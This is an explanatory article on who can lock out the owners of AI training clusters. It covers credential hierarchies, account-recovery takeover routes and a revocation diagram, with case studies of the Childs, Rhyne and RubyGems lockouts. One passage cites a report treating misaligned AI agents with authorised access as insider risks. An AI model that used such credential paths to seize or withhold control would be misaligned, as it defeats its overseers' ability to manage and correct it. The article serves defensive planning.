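# Insider control of administrative credentials over shared AI training infrastructure

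## What administrators of a training cluster control

An administrative credential is a password, key, token or account that lets its holder change a computer system or what other people may do on it. Companies and research institutions train large AI models on clusters, groups of specialised computers that work together on a single job. A small number of administrative credentials control each cluster, and whoever holds the highest-level ones can grant or remove other people's access. If that person shuts out their colleagues, or disappears with the only copy of a key, the organisation can no longer manage its own machines.

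### The parts of a cluster

The cluster that trained Solar Open, a South Korean language model, in late 2025 was small by industry standards but had all the usual parts. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the company that supplied the scheduling software, lists 63 servers with eight accelerators each, 504 in all. Accelerators are chips suited to the arithmetic of training, usually graphics processors (GPUs). One network carried data between the accelerators, a second linked the servers to storage, and a third handled management traffic. The storage system could hold about 2,250 terabytes of training data and checkpoints.

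A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state during training, from which the run can resume. According to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, it contains the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters at each step) and the seeds of the random number generators. The parameters, also called the model weights, are the numbers learned in training that together make up the model. During the longest phase of the Solar Open run, the cluster saved a checkpoint of roughly 1.3 terabytes about every 2.2 hours.

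The scheduler is the program that assigns machines to jobs. Accelerators in a large run work in lockstep, so the Solar Open training run needed 60 servers at once, and the scheduler either supplied all 60 or left the job in the queue. That left three spare servers. When operators suspected that a server was slowing the run, they kept it out by assigning it a small separate job. This was ordinary maintenance, but the same authority lets administrators decide whose jobs run at all.

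The largest developers use far more of these parts. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an xAI cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

### Who shares the machines

Within one company, research and product teams often compete for the same accelerators. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers outside language models were often refused or given too little computing time to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed the wider picture, saying long-term research still took up most of the company's computing power. A safety team without its own hardware depends on the same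 allocations.

Several companies may also run one cluster together. Upstage developed its Solar Open model on a cluster where SK Telecom operated the cloud service, Lablup supplied the scheduler, NVIDIA supplied the hardware and VAST Data supplied the storage. At first the training job took more than eight hours to start. The five companies found the cause only when they compared measurements from all their systems, and the fix involved changes to both Upstage's data files and the storage. In an arrangement like this, staff at several companies legitimately need deep access.

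*Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker et al., 2026) describes a cluster shared by universities, with sites in Graz and Krems, Austria. Researchers from many institutions sign in with their home institution's accounts. Four to five developers, equivalent to about 1.5 full-time posts, run the whole platform. They have not settled how each institution could set quotas for its own members without becoming a second authority on who belongs to the cluster and what they may use.

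### Credentials and insiders

An ordinary user of a cluster can submit jobs and work with their own files. Administrators have broader control, which on the Austrian cluster includes adding members, creating projects, granting remote login, changing storage quotas and archiving projects.

A root credential is the highest account or key in a system, ranking above the everyday administrative accounts. Its holder can grant or withdraw all other rights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, creates one with every new customer account and calls it the root user, which has "complete access to all AWS services and resources". AWS advises customers not to use the root user for daily work and to secure the account's recovery mechanisms as well as its password, since a person who controls recovery may be able to gain the root user's powers.

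Most people reach a cluster through an identity provider, the system that decides who a user is and signs them in to other systems. The US standards body NIST defines it more technically in its *Glossary*, as the system that creates a statement that a user has signed in and sends it to the system the user wants to enter. Single sign-on lets one account open many applications, but it makes them depend on one system. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues decided against hosting their identity provider off-site because a long break in the connection would have blocked every new login.

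The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines an insider as any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists vendors, custodians and repair staff as examples. A narrower definition is more useful for the control of a cluster, because knowledge alone does not let anyone change a password. Under this definition, an insider is anyone with authorised access, either current or not yet revoked. This includes executives, the cloud operator's technicians and dismissed employees whose accounts still work.

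The term "insider" also covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through their own account or a user's. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) supports this broader use by citing US national security, where AI models increasingly have authorised access to classified documents and networks. Official guidance has not clearly adopted it. CISA's definition covers persons, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material on AI in the agency's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide dealt with the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

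Rank is a poor guide to who could do damage. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI models, rates insider threats as moderately likely. It notes that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, while junior engineers work directly on training pipelines and model weights and attract less notice. Insiders can also cause harm without meaning to. CISA counts negligence and accidents as insider threats, and an administrator who loses the only key to a system locks the organisation out, just as one who hides it would.

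### Lockout, theft and tampering

In a lockout, the people who rightfully control a system lose the power to administer it. The closest standard term is *Account Access Removal* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry covers deleting, locking or altering accounts so that legitimate users cannot get in, and classes this as an attack on availability.

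A loss of availability and a lockout can overlap, but either can happen without the other. If a researcher's account stops working and an administrator can restore it in minutes, the researcher has lost access but the organisation is not locked out. A training run may also continue normally and save checkpoints during a lockout. The system is still available, but its owners have lost control of it because they cannot stop the job, give the machines to another team or remove the person in charge.

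MITRE ATT&CK notes that preventive controls cannot easily stop account removal, because it abuses normal features of the system. Every organisation needs someone who can close the accounts of people who leave, and a harmful removal looks like a routine one.

Theft of model weights is an attack on confidentiality. RAND (2024) points out that a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The developer still has its own copy and full control of the cluster, but nobody can reliably retrieve the stolen copy. An owner locked out of a cluster, by contrast, may recover everything except the lost time by regaining the root credential.

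Tampering is an attack on integrity, in which someone changes the data, code or weights so that training produces a different model from the one its developers intended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, cites a press report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training through unauthorised code changes. Reuters relayed the allegation second-hand from a Chinese news source. Even so, it illustrates that an intern could probably do this with ordinary access to the code, without a root credential. Tampering can also go unnoticed for a long time, while a lockout becomes obvious as soon as the rightful administrators try to change something.

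One credential may permit all of these attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for long runs and a portable copy of the model. An administrator with full rights over checkpoint storage could therefore copy a checkpoint, alter it, or deny everyone else access to it, and without access the team could not resume the run. The foundation finds a similar concentration of control in the management plane, the systems that configure and control the servers, where a single compromise can spread across the whole cluster. The attacks can also support one another. MITRE ATT&CK notes that intruders sometimes remove other people's access first to slow the response while they do further damage.

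Work on AI security has paid most attention to theft and tampering. RAND's study excludes integrity and availability. The section on insiders in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers people who might misuse, exfiltrate or maliciously modify a model. The Foundation for American Innovation wants data centres to plan for incidents that include weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and manipulation of training data. Neither list includes loss of administrative control. The omission matters because a defence against theft can make a lockout easier. A developer that gives fewer people access to its weights has fewer potential thieves, but if it also cuts the number of administrators, each remaining one becomes harder to overrule or replace.

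### Why administrators hold broad power

Large training runs often break down, and people have to repair them. A single GPU failure can halt the whole job. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days of its Llama 3 run, or about one every three hours. Engineers also stop runs on purpose to improve the code or correct the data. Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 of these manual restarts at ByteDance in three months, 17 per cent of all incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 separate runs in ten days.

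When a faulty machine stops a training run, someone must find it, take it out of service, bring in a replacement, rebuild the software environment and load the latest checkpoint. This work requires access to the servers, the scheduler and the storage, so an engineer with rights over only one of them would have to wait for colleagues to do the rest.

Lablup found 17 occasions in the Solar Open records when staff restored training by hand. The stoppages lasted from zero to 53 hours, with a median of 3.3, and the long ones followed faults that occurred at night or on weekends. A job on 60 servers loses about 25,000 accelerator-hours of training in 53 hours. Halting a suspicious run to investigate it also loses computing time, which puts similar pressure on operators making security decisions.

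The cluster's automatic retries restored training in four of 12 series of attempts, with a median stoppage of 1.9 hours. The other eight failed, mostly because of software or network faults that a restart could not fix. In another episode, technicians had replaced broken hardware but nobody had renewed the GPU licences. The servers could not rejoin the cluster, and the retries failed for hours. Only a person with the right access could fix this. Automatic recovery also needs privileged access, so whoever administers the recovery system has considerable power over the cluster.

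### Too few holders, or too many signatures

The need to prevent one person from capturing the cluster conflicts with the need to ensure that someone can always control it. If one person holds the root credential, that person can capture the cluster, and an illness, a lost device or a bitter resignation can leave nobody in control. Adding a second holder who can act alone reduces the risk of losing control but does not prevent capture, because either holder could abuse the credential and one may be able to remove the other.

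The organisation can instead require both credential holders to agree. Neither can then seize the cluster alone, but work stops if either is absent or refuses. Each additional required signature makes seizure harder and stoppages more likely. The Austrian team, with 1.5 staff positions, would struggle to find three approvers on a Sunday night. Solar Open, which had five organisations behind it, still had stoppages of up to two days that were not caused by missing approvals.

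It matters which actions the rule covers, because some are more urgent than others. A failed run may need to be restarted overnight. Removing a fellow administrator's root access can usually wait until the next working day, unless an intruder has stolen that administrator's credentials, when any delay helps the intruder.

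## Where control comes down to one credential

Each system in a training cluster has its own highest-privilege account. Some of these accounts can reset or remove others, and some depend on a mailbox or telephone that a different administrator controls. To find out who could lock everyone else out, an organisation has to know what each administrator controls, who can overrule them and how administrators regain lost access.

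*High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US agency NIST (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a supercomputer into four zones. People sign in through the access zone, jobs run in the computing zone, and data sits in the storage zone. Administrators configure all three from the management zone. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a set of security controls for the same four zones, would let only system administrators log in to the management and storage zones. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) lists AI model training among the uses of these systems.

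### Identity provider

The identity administrator decides who can sign in and with what role. The administrator can cut a colleague off from the scheduler, the code and the cloud console by disabling one account. Jobs already running usually continue, and accounts that exist only within one system, such as a cloud root user, still work.

The NIST draft encourages single sign-on within a cluster where appropriate. It also lets people who have passed a second check on entering the cluster, such as a code from a device, move between servers under the same identity without repeating the check. Both practices give the identity administrator more influence over the cluster.

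In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the highest role is Global Administrator. Any holder can normally remove another holder. MITRE ATT&CK records that the extortion group LAPSUS$ removed an organisation's global administrator accounts and locked it out completely.

A company can also lose access to the role by accident. Entra ID blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator account, but Microsoft warns that it does not stop someone from deleting or disabling that account in the company's own on-site directory. Approval rules can also lock out every administrator. If every administrator must get approval each time they activate the role, and the company has named no approvers, the default approvers are the administrators whose role is currently active. When none is active, nobody can approve a request.

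Another Global Administrator can repair most mistakes. Otherwise, the organisation must use an emergency account it set up beforehand or persuade the vendor that it is the rightful owner.

An identity administrator may also control the cloud. Microsoft designed its Azure cloud so that the identity administrator, called a Global Administrator, ranks above the cloud administrators. A Global Administrator does not necessarily start with access to the company's subscriptions, which Azure uses to group and bill resources. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains how Global Administrators can give themselves access to all of them, for example after a user has lost access.

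### Cloud root account

The root user of a cloud account can close the account and repair damage that other administrators cannot. On AWS, the root user can restore permissions if the only ordinary administrator accidentally removes their own, and can undo a storage rule that denies access to everyone. Staff can work normally for months without root access if none of these faults occurs.

Large companies usually have many AWS accounts, with one management account above the others. Its administrators can delete the root credentials of a member account, block their recovery or close the account. They can also change the email address of a member's root user, according to AWS's *Updating the root user email address for a member account*. They can therefore override a research team even if it holds the root password for its own training account. Nobody inside the company has comparable powers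 over the root user of the management account.

A root user who has lost the password can reset it through the account's email address. AWS warns that anyone who controls both that address and the account's main telephone number can also get past the second sign-in check. Whoever runs the mailbox and the telephone may therefore be able to take over the root user without having any cloud permissions.

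AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user* advises customers who have lost a corporate mailbox to ask their IT administrators for help. A customer who owns the email domain can also restore a deleted address. When administrators had left a company, AWS (2019) recommended asking them for the credentials. This was the only option if the account used a former administrator's private email address, because AWS Support could not change the credentials "for any reason".

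AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* recommends giving the root user an email address on the company's own domain, preferably one that reaches several people, and a phone kept only for this purpose. It also recommends a two-person rule, so that no one person has everything needed to sign in as root. Customers should avoid circular dependencies, such as a recovery mailbox hosted in the account it is meant to recover.

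AWS allows up to eight second-factor devices for each account. Registering more than one turns off the procedure for recovering the account after a device is lost. This prevents an intruder from using the procedure to get in, but an owner who loses a device then depends on different people holding the spares.

### Scheduler and orchestration

Two common schedulers are Slurm, which queues jobs on supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers (packages that hold a program and the other software it needs). The administrator of either system decides whose jobs run and can stop other users' jobs. Under the NIST draft, ordinary users can reach only the servers the scheduler has assigned them, so a researcher whom the administrator excludes would lose access to the accelerators even with a valid login.

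Whoever controls the machine that runs the scheduler can usually overrule the scheduler's administrator. With Slurm, this takes root access to the control server, where the scheduler's settings are stored. With a Kubernetes service rented from a cloud company, the owner of the cloud account can usually appoint a new cluster administrator. An organisation that has saved its configuration can also rebuild the scheduler, though this may interrupt running jobs.

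Dividing the servers among several administrators may give less protection than it appears to. Guo and colleagues warn that, in some configurations, root access to one compute server amounts to root access throughout the system. Three administrators with root access to different servers could then each control every server. According to the NIST draft, privileges in one zone may not carry over automatically to another, so each organisation has to check how its cluster behaves.

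### Code pipeline and configuration

A deployment pipeline is an automated process that tests code changes and installs them on the machines. Its administrator decides who may change the training code, what checks a change must pass and which version the cluster runs. Engineers who lose access may still have copies of the code on their own computers, but they cannot get a correction into the training run.

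Code is therefore among the easier things to recover. The pipeline's own credentials are a bigger problem, because the pipeline needs accounts on the servers to install software, and whoever administers it may be able to use those accounts indirectly. An organisation that lists only its human administrators would miss this access.

Clusters also use configuration management, a system that records how each server should be set up. Guo and colleagues describe regular checks that compare the servers with this record and correct any differences. If an engineer repairs a server by hand without changing the record, the next check can undo the repair. Rightful administrators who regain access to the servers therefore also need control of the configuration system to make their repairs last.

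Often, fewer people can use that system than can enter the rest of the management zone, so few can restore control of it. The administrator of the servers that host the pipeline and the configuration records can normally overrule the people who run them. Recovery is faster if the organisation has kept earlier versions of the configuration, which Guo and colleagues include among the contents of the management zone.

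### Secrets store and encryption keys

Programs need credentials too, for example when a training job fetches data from storage. A secrets store holds these passwords and keys and supplies them on request. If the store's administrator withdraws them, a job may keep running until it next has to sign in, and then fail. The usual fix is to issue new credentials, which is possible as long as someone still controls the systems they open.

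Encryption keys are harder to replace, because a new key cannot decrypt data encrypted with the old one. Guo and colleagues favour encryption by user or group, which prevents even a system administrator from reading a user's files. But the administrator also cannot recover those files if the only person with the key leaves.

AWS's customer support can recover a key that nobody has permission to manage, but staff first confirm the request through the root user's main telephone number. In that case the cloud root user can overrule the key administrator, and control of the telephone matters again. If somebody has destroyed the key itself and no copy survives, no administrator can recover the data. Some services delay deletion to leave time for an objection.

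### Checkpoint storage and backups

The storage administrator controls access to the checkpoints, and a team shut out of them would have to restart an interrupted run from the beginning.

Guo and colleagues find that organisations generally cannot separate administrative rights over cluster storage from rights over the computing resources it supports. Most cluster file systems rely on the operating system of each connected server to enforce access rules, so a server administrator can often reach the files even if managing storage is not part of their job. Cloud storage can have a clearer hierarchy. In AWS, for example, the root user can remove a rule that denies access to everyone.

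There may be no backup to restore, because operators of large computing systems often leave users to back up their own data. One reason is the volume of data. At the rate that Lablup reported for the longest phase of the Solar Open run, keeping every checkpoint would take about 14 terabytes of storage a day. The NIST draft gives priority to configuration data and critical project data. After a lockout, a copy of the configuration helps people regain control of the machines, and a copy of a recent checkpoint saves the training work.

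The backup administrator controls whether anyone can restore those copies. If the backups are in the same cloud account as the cluster, the root user of that account can usually overrule the backup administrator and may be able to remove the backups. A copy held elsewhere helps only if its credentials do not depend on the same people. Guo and colleagues point out that backup systems in the same area as the cluster face the same physical dangers.

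### Hardware controllers, building and power

A server usually contains a small second computer, the hardware management controller, which keeps working when the main system fails. An administrator can use it to turn the server on or off remotely and to install an operating system. Whoever controls it therefore has more power over the server than the root user, whose rights exist only within the operating system. Other administrators cannot remotely restart machines that have stopped responding unless they also have access to the controllers.

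Someone standing at a machine can usually reset its controller. Resetting every controller this way is practical for the 63 servers of the Solar Open cluster but would take much longer on a cluster of thousands. When a company rents its machines, the cloud provider normally runs the controllers, and the customer has to rely on the provider's staff and interests.

Physical recovery also depends on who can enter the building. The facilities manager controls the doors, power and cooling. The manager can keep everyone else from reaching the hardware by refusing entry, and can stop a cluster without signing in to it, although cutting the power does not reveal the cluster's passwords. The building's owner can overrule the manager, but if the owner refuses entry, the tenant has to rely on its contract or the courts.

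The NIST draft lets organisations decide whether the computing zone needs emergency power, because supplying it is expensive and an interrupted job can restart without affecting its results. A full spare cluster is often too expensive, so the draft suggests agreements with similar institutions or a cloud provider instead. Either could let training continue after a dispute over a building, provided the organisation can still reach its code, keys and checkpoints.

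### Drawing who can revoke whom

Reviewing each layer separately can miss a route that passes through several of them. A simple diagram shows these routes. Each credential is a point, and an arrow runs from credential A to credential B if the holder of A can reset, revoke or take over B without anyone else's agreement. A reaches B if a path of one or more arrows leads from A to B.

A credential is a single point of control if it reaches every other credential and no other credential reaches it. A diagram can contain at most one such credential, because if A and B both met the definition, A would reach B, which the definition rules out.

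A diagram can show a serious weakness even when control doesn't come down to one credential. If two credentials can each reach the other and all the rest, whichever holder acts first can shut the other out. If two holders each have a credential that no one else can reach, neither can capture everything, but if one of those credentials is lost, nobody else in the organisation can restore it.

A reviewer can trace control of a credential by identifying who can disable it, reset its password or replace its second-factor device, and who runs the mailbox or telephone line that receives its recovery messages. The mailbox may depend on a domain name, which has its own administrator. The reviewer continues until the trail leads outside the organisation. Because account recovery can depend on them, AWS treats email servers, domain names and telephone providers as part of the security perimeter, and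 it advises customers to test recovery as well as ordinary sign-in.

Some details need a note beside the arrow, such as how long a reset takes. A three-day reset gives little protection against someone who can remove the other administrators in minutes. Two credentials held by one person count as a single point when considering what that person could do. If a system requires two people to approve a change, neither gets an arrow for acting alone.

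### A worked example

A hypothetical company has five credentials, one each for the identity administrator, the cloud root user, the cluster administrator, the key administrator and the backup administrator. The last three sign in through an identity system that an outside vendor hosts, and they get their permissions from a single cloud account like those AWS offers.

According to the company's official list of access rights, the identity administrator can block the cluster, key and backup administrators, and the cloud root user can do the same by withdrawing their permissions. Neither appears to have power over the other, because the root user signs in directly with a password and a device. The list therefore seems to show no single point of control.

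The list leaves out account recovery. The root user's recovery mailbox is an ordinary company mailbox, and the identity administrator can give anyone access to it. The company also runs its telephone numbers through the identity system, including the number on the cloud account. The identity administrator can therefore take over the root account through its recovery process, which makes the identity administrator a single point of control. Keeping a sealed copy of the root password in a safe does not change this, because the identity administrator can have the password reset.

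The company then gives the recovery route to a separate officer, such as the company secretary. The new mailbox is on a service and domain outside the identity system, and the recovery number belongs to a phone that the IT department does not manage. The officer's recovery credential becomes a sixth point in the diagram.

| Credential | Can reach before the change | Can reach after the change |
|---|---|---|
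| Identity administrator | Cloud root, cluster, key and backup administrators | Cluster, key and backup administrators |
| Cloud root user | Cluster, key and backup administrators | Cluster, key and backup administrators |
| Cluster administrator | None | None |
| Key administrator | None | None |
| Backup administrator | None | None |
| Recovery officer | Not yet in place | Cloud root, cluster, key and backup administrators |

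The identity administrator can still block three colleagues from signing in, but the root user can now create accounts for them directly in the cloud. The recovery officer can take over the root account and everything below it, but not the identity system. No single person can reach all the other credentials any more.

After the change, nobody in the diagram can restore the recovery officer's access, and there is still nobody who can restore the identity administrator's. The company needs a second route into the identity system and a plan for the officer's absence. It also has to consider how much power it has given the officer, who holds both the mailbox and the telephone. AWS's two-person rule would assign these to different people.

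AWS advises using a company email address. An address on the company's domain stays with the organisation when an employee leaves, but the company's usual email administrator may control it. An address on a separate domain that the company owns also stays with the organisation, and is outside that administrator's control as long as they do not manage the domain's registration.

The same repair would have a different result if the company hosted its identity system inside the cloud account. Before the repair, the identity administrator and the cloud root user could each take over the other, so whoever moved first would have the advantage. After it, the recovery officer could take over the cloud root account, and through it the identity system and everything else, which would make the officer the single point of control. To prevent this, the company would have to move the identity system out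 of the account or divide the officer's credential.

On Azure, the company would have to limit the Global Administrator role. Moving a mailbox would not be enough, because Global Administrators can give themselves access to the cloud subscriptions directly.

### What the diagram leaves out

Some control comes from knowledge. One engineer may be the only person who remembers how to restart the storage system or which servers must come back first, so colleagues could have every necessary password and still be unable to restore the cluster. The NIST draft calls for a detailed configuration plan that describes how the zones and components depend on each other. Such a plan helps only if someone other than that engineer can follow it.

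An organisation may also have accounts that nobody has recorded. A supplier may have kept a support login after installation, or an old program may still use the cloud root user's key. AWS recommends deleting root keys. Until the organisation finds these accounts, it may believe it has removed someone's last route into the cluster when another remains.

The diagram also leaves out who gives orders to the people holding the credentials. A chief executive with no account on the cluster may still be able to tell the identity administrator to remove a colleague's access, and the administrator would do so with rights the diagram already shows.

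## What recorded lockouts show

For twelve days in July 2008, San Francisco could not administer its computer network because one engineer had the only working passwords and refused to hand them over. The network kept running, so most city employees would have noticed nothing. A six-month criminal trial and an appeal followed, and the court record describes in unusual detail how the engineer gained sole control with his manager's knowledge.

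### San Francisco's FiberWAN

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the department that ran the city's computer systems. In 2005 the department assigned him to build FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that would carry email, databases and internet access for most city departments. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), all the network engineers could at first see FiberWAN's configurations, the settings its devices need to work. Childs's assistant, Glacier Ybanez, also had the administrative password.

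Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment. When he returned in spring 2007, his password no longer worked and the backup configurations were gone from the shared server. Childs would not give him the new password because Ybanez might reveal it to management. From then on, Childs was the only administrator.

Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007, when a city department had trouble reaching a state database. Childs was away and Ybanez could not get in to help. Tong saw the danger but did not confront Childs because he feared Childs would retaliate by working less. Tong was under pressure to finish the network, and he hoped to move Childs to another project in six to nine months. If Childs had still not shared the password by then, Tong expected to set a new one with the devices' built-in recovery feature.

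Tong later helped weaken that fallback. In December 2007 a power failure wiped the configuration of a device at the Human Services Agency, because Childs had kept it in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The agency's security officer objected. Childs said he wanted to prevent anyone from extracting the configuration through the recovery feature, and he suggested turning the feature off instead. The officer and Tong agreed, and Childs turned it off on departmental devices across the city. He could not do this on the core routers, so he left them in a state where a recovery attempt would erase their configurations.

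Tong had another possible safeguard. Before long absences, Childs gave him a sealed envelope that supposedly contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he had not used them, so he never learned whether they would have worked.

In February 2008 Tong ordered Childs to give Ybanez access, and then to give Tong the passwords. Childs refused both orders. The department's chief operating officer, Richard Robinson, did not learn that Childs was the sole administrator until June, after Childs angrily confronted a security manager who was taking inventory of the equipment.

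Officials called Childs to a meeting on 9 July to tell him they were reassigning him and to collect the passwords. Childs told Robinson that he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work. He later admitted that he had changed the password that morning. The city placed him on leave, and he left with a city laptop and an encrypted backup of the configurations.

Police arrested Childs on 12 July. Consultants and city staff could not find a way in. They postponed maintenance on the data centre's power supply, because cutting the power might have erased the configurations, and they delayed connecting two more departments. On 21 July Childs, through his lawyer, gave the passwords and the backup to Mayor Gavin Newsom. The first attempt to use them failed, and Childs had to supply more information. Within days several engineers had administrative access.

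### Denial of service on a working network

The jury convicted Childs under a California law against knowingly and without permission disrupting computer services or denying them to an authorised user. Email and databases had worked throughout, and Childs argued that he had not denied anyone service and had only inconvenienced the city.

The appeal judges treated administration as a service in its own right. The city could not appoint a new administrator, remove Childs, change the network, connect more departments or monitor the network's integrity. The judges held that each of these restrictions denied computer services to the department that ran the network.

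On that reasoning, the owners of a training cluster could suffer a denial of service while their training run continued normally. But the run would probably not go twelve days without faults. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, it would have more than 90 unexpected interruptions in that time. With the owners locked out, the run would soon stop unless automatic recovery dealt with the faults or the insider kept repairing them.

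Childs also argued that the law was meant for outside hackers. The judges pointed out that this offence, unlike several others in the same statute, does not require unauthorised access. California's legislature had also narrowed the defence for acts within the scope of employment in 1999, to close a loophole for disaffected employees. The judges accepted that the law does not make every misuse of a work computer a crime.

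The court certified for publication its ruling that the offence can apply to employees, but not the parts of its opinion on denial of service and restitution. Litigants in other California cases therefore generally cannot cite those parts as precedent.

### Who was entitled to the passwords

At trial Childs said he had acted to protect the network. He claimed that Robinson and other officials lacked the skill to run it and so were not authorised users. He argued that after the city reassigned him, nobody left in the department was qualified. He also cited Tong's instructions to keep unqualified people out.

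His position was partly reasonable. The city had asked him to give the passwords while staff and representatives of Cisco, which made the network equipment, listened by speakerphone. Three experts testified that giving an administrative password this way was unwise. A defence expert added that managers do not generally need administrative access.

The California Court of Appeal based its answer on ownership and on Childs's change of role. By the time Robinson asked for the passwords, Childs knew that someone else would have to take over and would need them to do so. The city owned the network and had a right to the information, whether or not Robinson could have configured a router himself.

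Childs's conduct also undermined the security argument. He could have given the passwords privately to a qualified colleague, but he had already refused to give them to Ybanez, who had used them before and had passed a police background check. He had also applied for copyright in the city's configurations, which put confidential details of the network in the Library of Congress, where the public could read them.

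The dispute was mainly about the difference between being fit to use a credential and being entitled to decide who holds it. A cluster's owner may not know how to restart the scheduler and still have the right to appoint someone who does. An organisation can settle much of this in advance by naming who will receive a departing administrator's passwords and specifying a private way to hand them over.

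### What the lockout cost

The trial court sentenced Childs to four years in prison, two for the offence and two because the loss exceeded $200,000. It also ordered him to pay restitution of about $1.49 million, the sum of two amounts:

- $379,861 for the city's efforts to regain access between 9 and 21 July
- $1,105,929 for security work after it had regained access

Childs accepted the first amount but disputed the second, saying the city would have had the same expenses if he had handed over the passwords and resigned. The judges disagreed, finding that the city could reasonably investigate whether Childs or anyone else still had a way into the network, even without evidence that he had used one. After the meeting on 9 July, staff had found two padlocked filing cabinets in his laboratory with running equipment inside, through which someone outside the building could have reached the network.

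About three-quarters of the total was therefore for making the network trustworthy again. The total is a generous measure of the damage because it includes a new citywide security system that Childs called an upgrade. The city also had to prove its losses only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the conviction required. Even so, a cluster's owners would face the same kind of work. After regaining the root credential, they would still have to find out what the insider had changed and what other access remained.

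### Extortion at a New Jersey company

Childs had been the sole administrator for more than a year before the city lost control. Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, prepared his attack in about a month. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty* (2026), he used unauthorised remote sessions in November 2023 to schedule tasks that would delete network administrators' accounts, change other passwords and shut down servers.

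The tasks started running on 25 November. According to Bitdefender, employees began receiving notices at about 4 p.m. that their passwords had changed. Administrators then found that the domain administrator accounts, which control access across a company's network, no longer existed. An extortion email arrived 44 minutes after the first notices. It demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, and threatened to shut down 40 more servers every day until the company paid.

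The email also claimed that the company's backups were gone. The U.S. Department of Justice did not list deleting backups among the acts it described when it announced the plea, so the claim may have been a bluff. The company could not have relied on that in the first hours, because administrators who have lost their accounts may be unable to check whether the backups still exist.

Police arrested Rhyne in August 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former employee national industrial company arrested attempted data extortion* (2024) lists charges of extortion, intentional damage to a protected computer and wire fraud. On 1 April 2026 he pleaded guilty to the first two, which carry maximum prison terms of five and ten years respectively. When prosecutors announced the plea, they did not say how long the company took to recover or what the attack cost it.

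San Francisco could still use its network while it negotiated for the passwords. The New Jersey company was locked out and threatened with shutdowns, so each day of delay could make the damage worse. An insider could put the same pressure on the owners of a training cluster by stopping jobs or threatening the checkpoints.

### The RubyGems root account

RubyGems.org distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The nonprofit Ruby Central operates the service on AWS. In September 2025, André Arko, one of the service's long-standing operators, changed the AWS root user's password. Ruby Central called the change unauthorised, while Arko described it as an emergency defence of the service.

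According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025), the three people with access to the vault that held the root password were two employees and Arko. On 18 September Ruby Central emailed Arko that it was ending his production access and his paid on-call work. Staff removed his personal AWS credentials but did not change the shared root password. About ten and a half hours after the email, someone signed in as root and changed the password. Two minutes later the same person began to reduce other administrators' privileges.

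The service kept running, and Ruby Central did not notice for more than eleven days. On 30 September Arko emailed to say that he still had root access, and a blogger published screenshots of it within minutes. Ruby Central's staff then found that the password in their vault no longer worked. They reset it and regained control within four minutes.

The reset was probably quick because the organisation still controlled the account's email address. Arko (2025) writes in *The RubyGems “security incident”* that he left every account registered to a shared Ruby Central address so that the organisation would keep overall control.

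By a strict definition, this was hardly a lockout, because Ruby Central could recover the root password in minutes whenever it tried. But its staff did not know during those eleven days that they had lost the use of it, and in an emergency they would have discovered the problem while trying to respond.

The two sides disagree about Arko's authority and motives. He says he was the primary on-call engineer, responsible for defending the service. Ruby Central had removed the team's permissions on GitHub, which hosts the code, then restored them six days later and removed them again the next day. Its open source director, Marty Haught, apologised to the team within minutes of the second removal. Arko writes that he could not tell who had authorised what, suspected hacked accounts or a deception, and locked down the AWS account to keep attackers out.

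Ruby Central's timeline counts against this, because it shows that Arko changed the password after an email from Ruby Central had ended his on-call work. He also accepts that he realised within a couple of days that the removals were deliberate. He says he then left the accounts alone, confident that Ruby Central's security staff would soon remove his access. His fear of an attack could explain what he did on the first night, but not why he waited until 30 September to tell Ruby Central that he still had root access, or why his email that day did not mention the changed password. Ruby Central learned of the change from an AWS report on the account's credentials.

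Ruby Central also made serious mistakes. It blamed the incident partly on failing to change the root password and not considering that someone might have copied it out of the vault. Arko says instead that staff removed him from a vault called "Ruby Central", but he could still open one called "RubyGems", where the operators kept their credentials. In either case, changing the root password when he left would have kept him out of the root account.

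Some access may have remained even after the clean-up. Ruby Central reported that on 30 September it had revoked all the associated accounts and old credentials it identified. But on 5 October Arko told Haught that several other shared credentials still worked.

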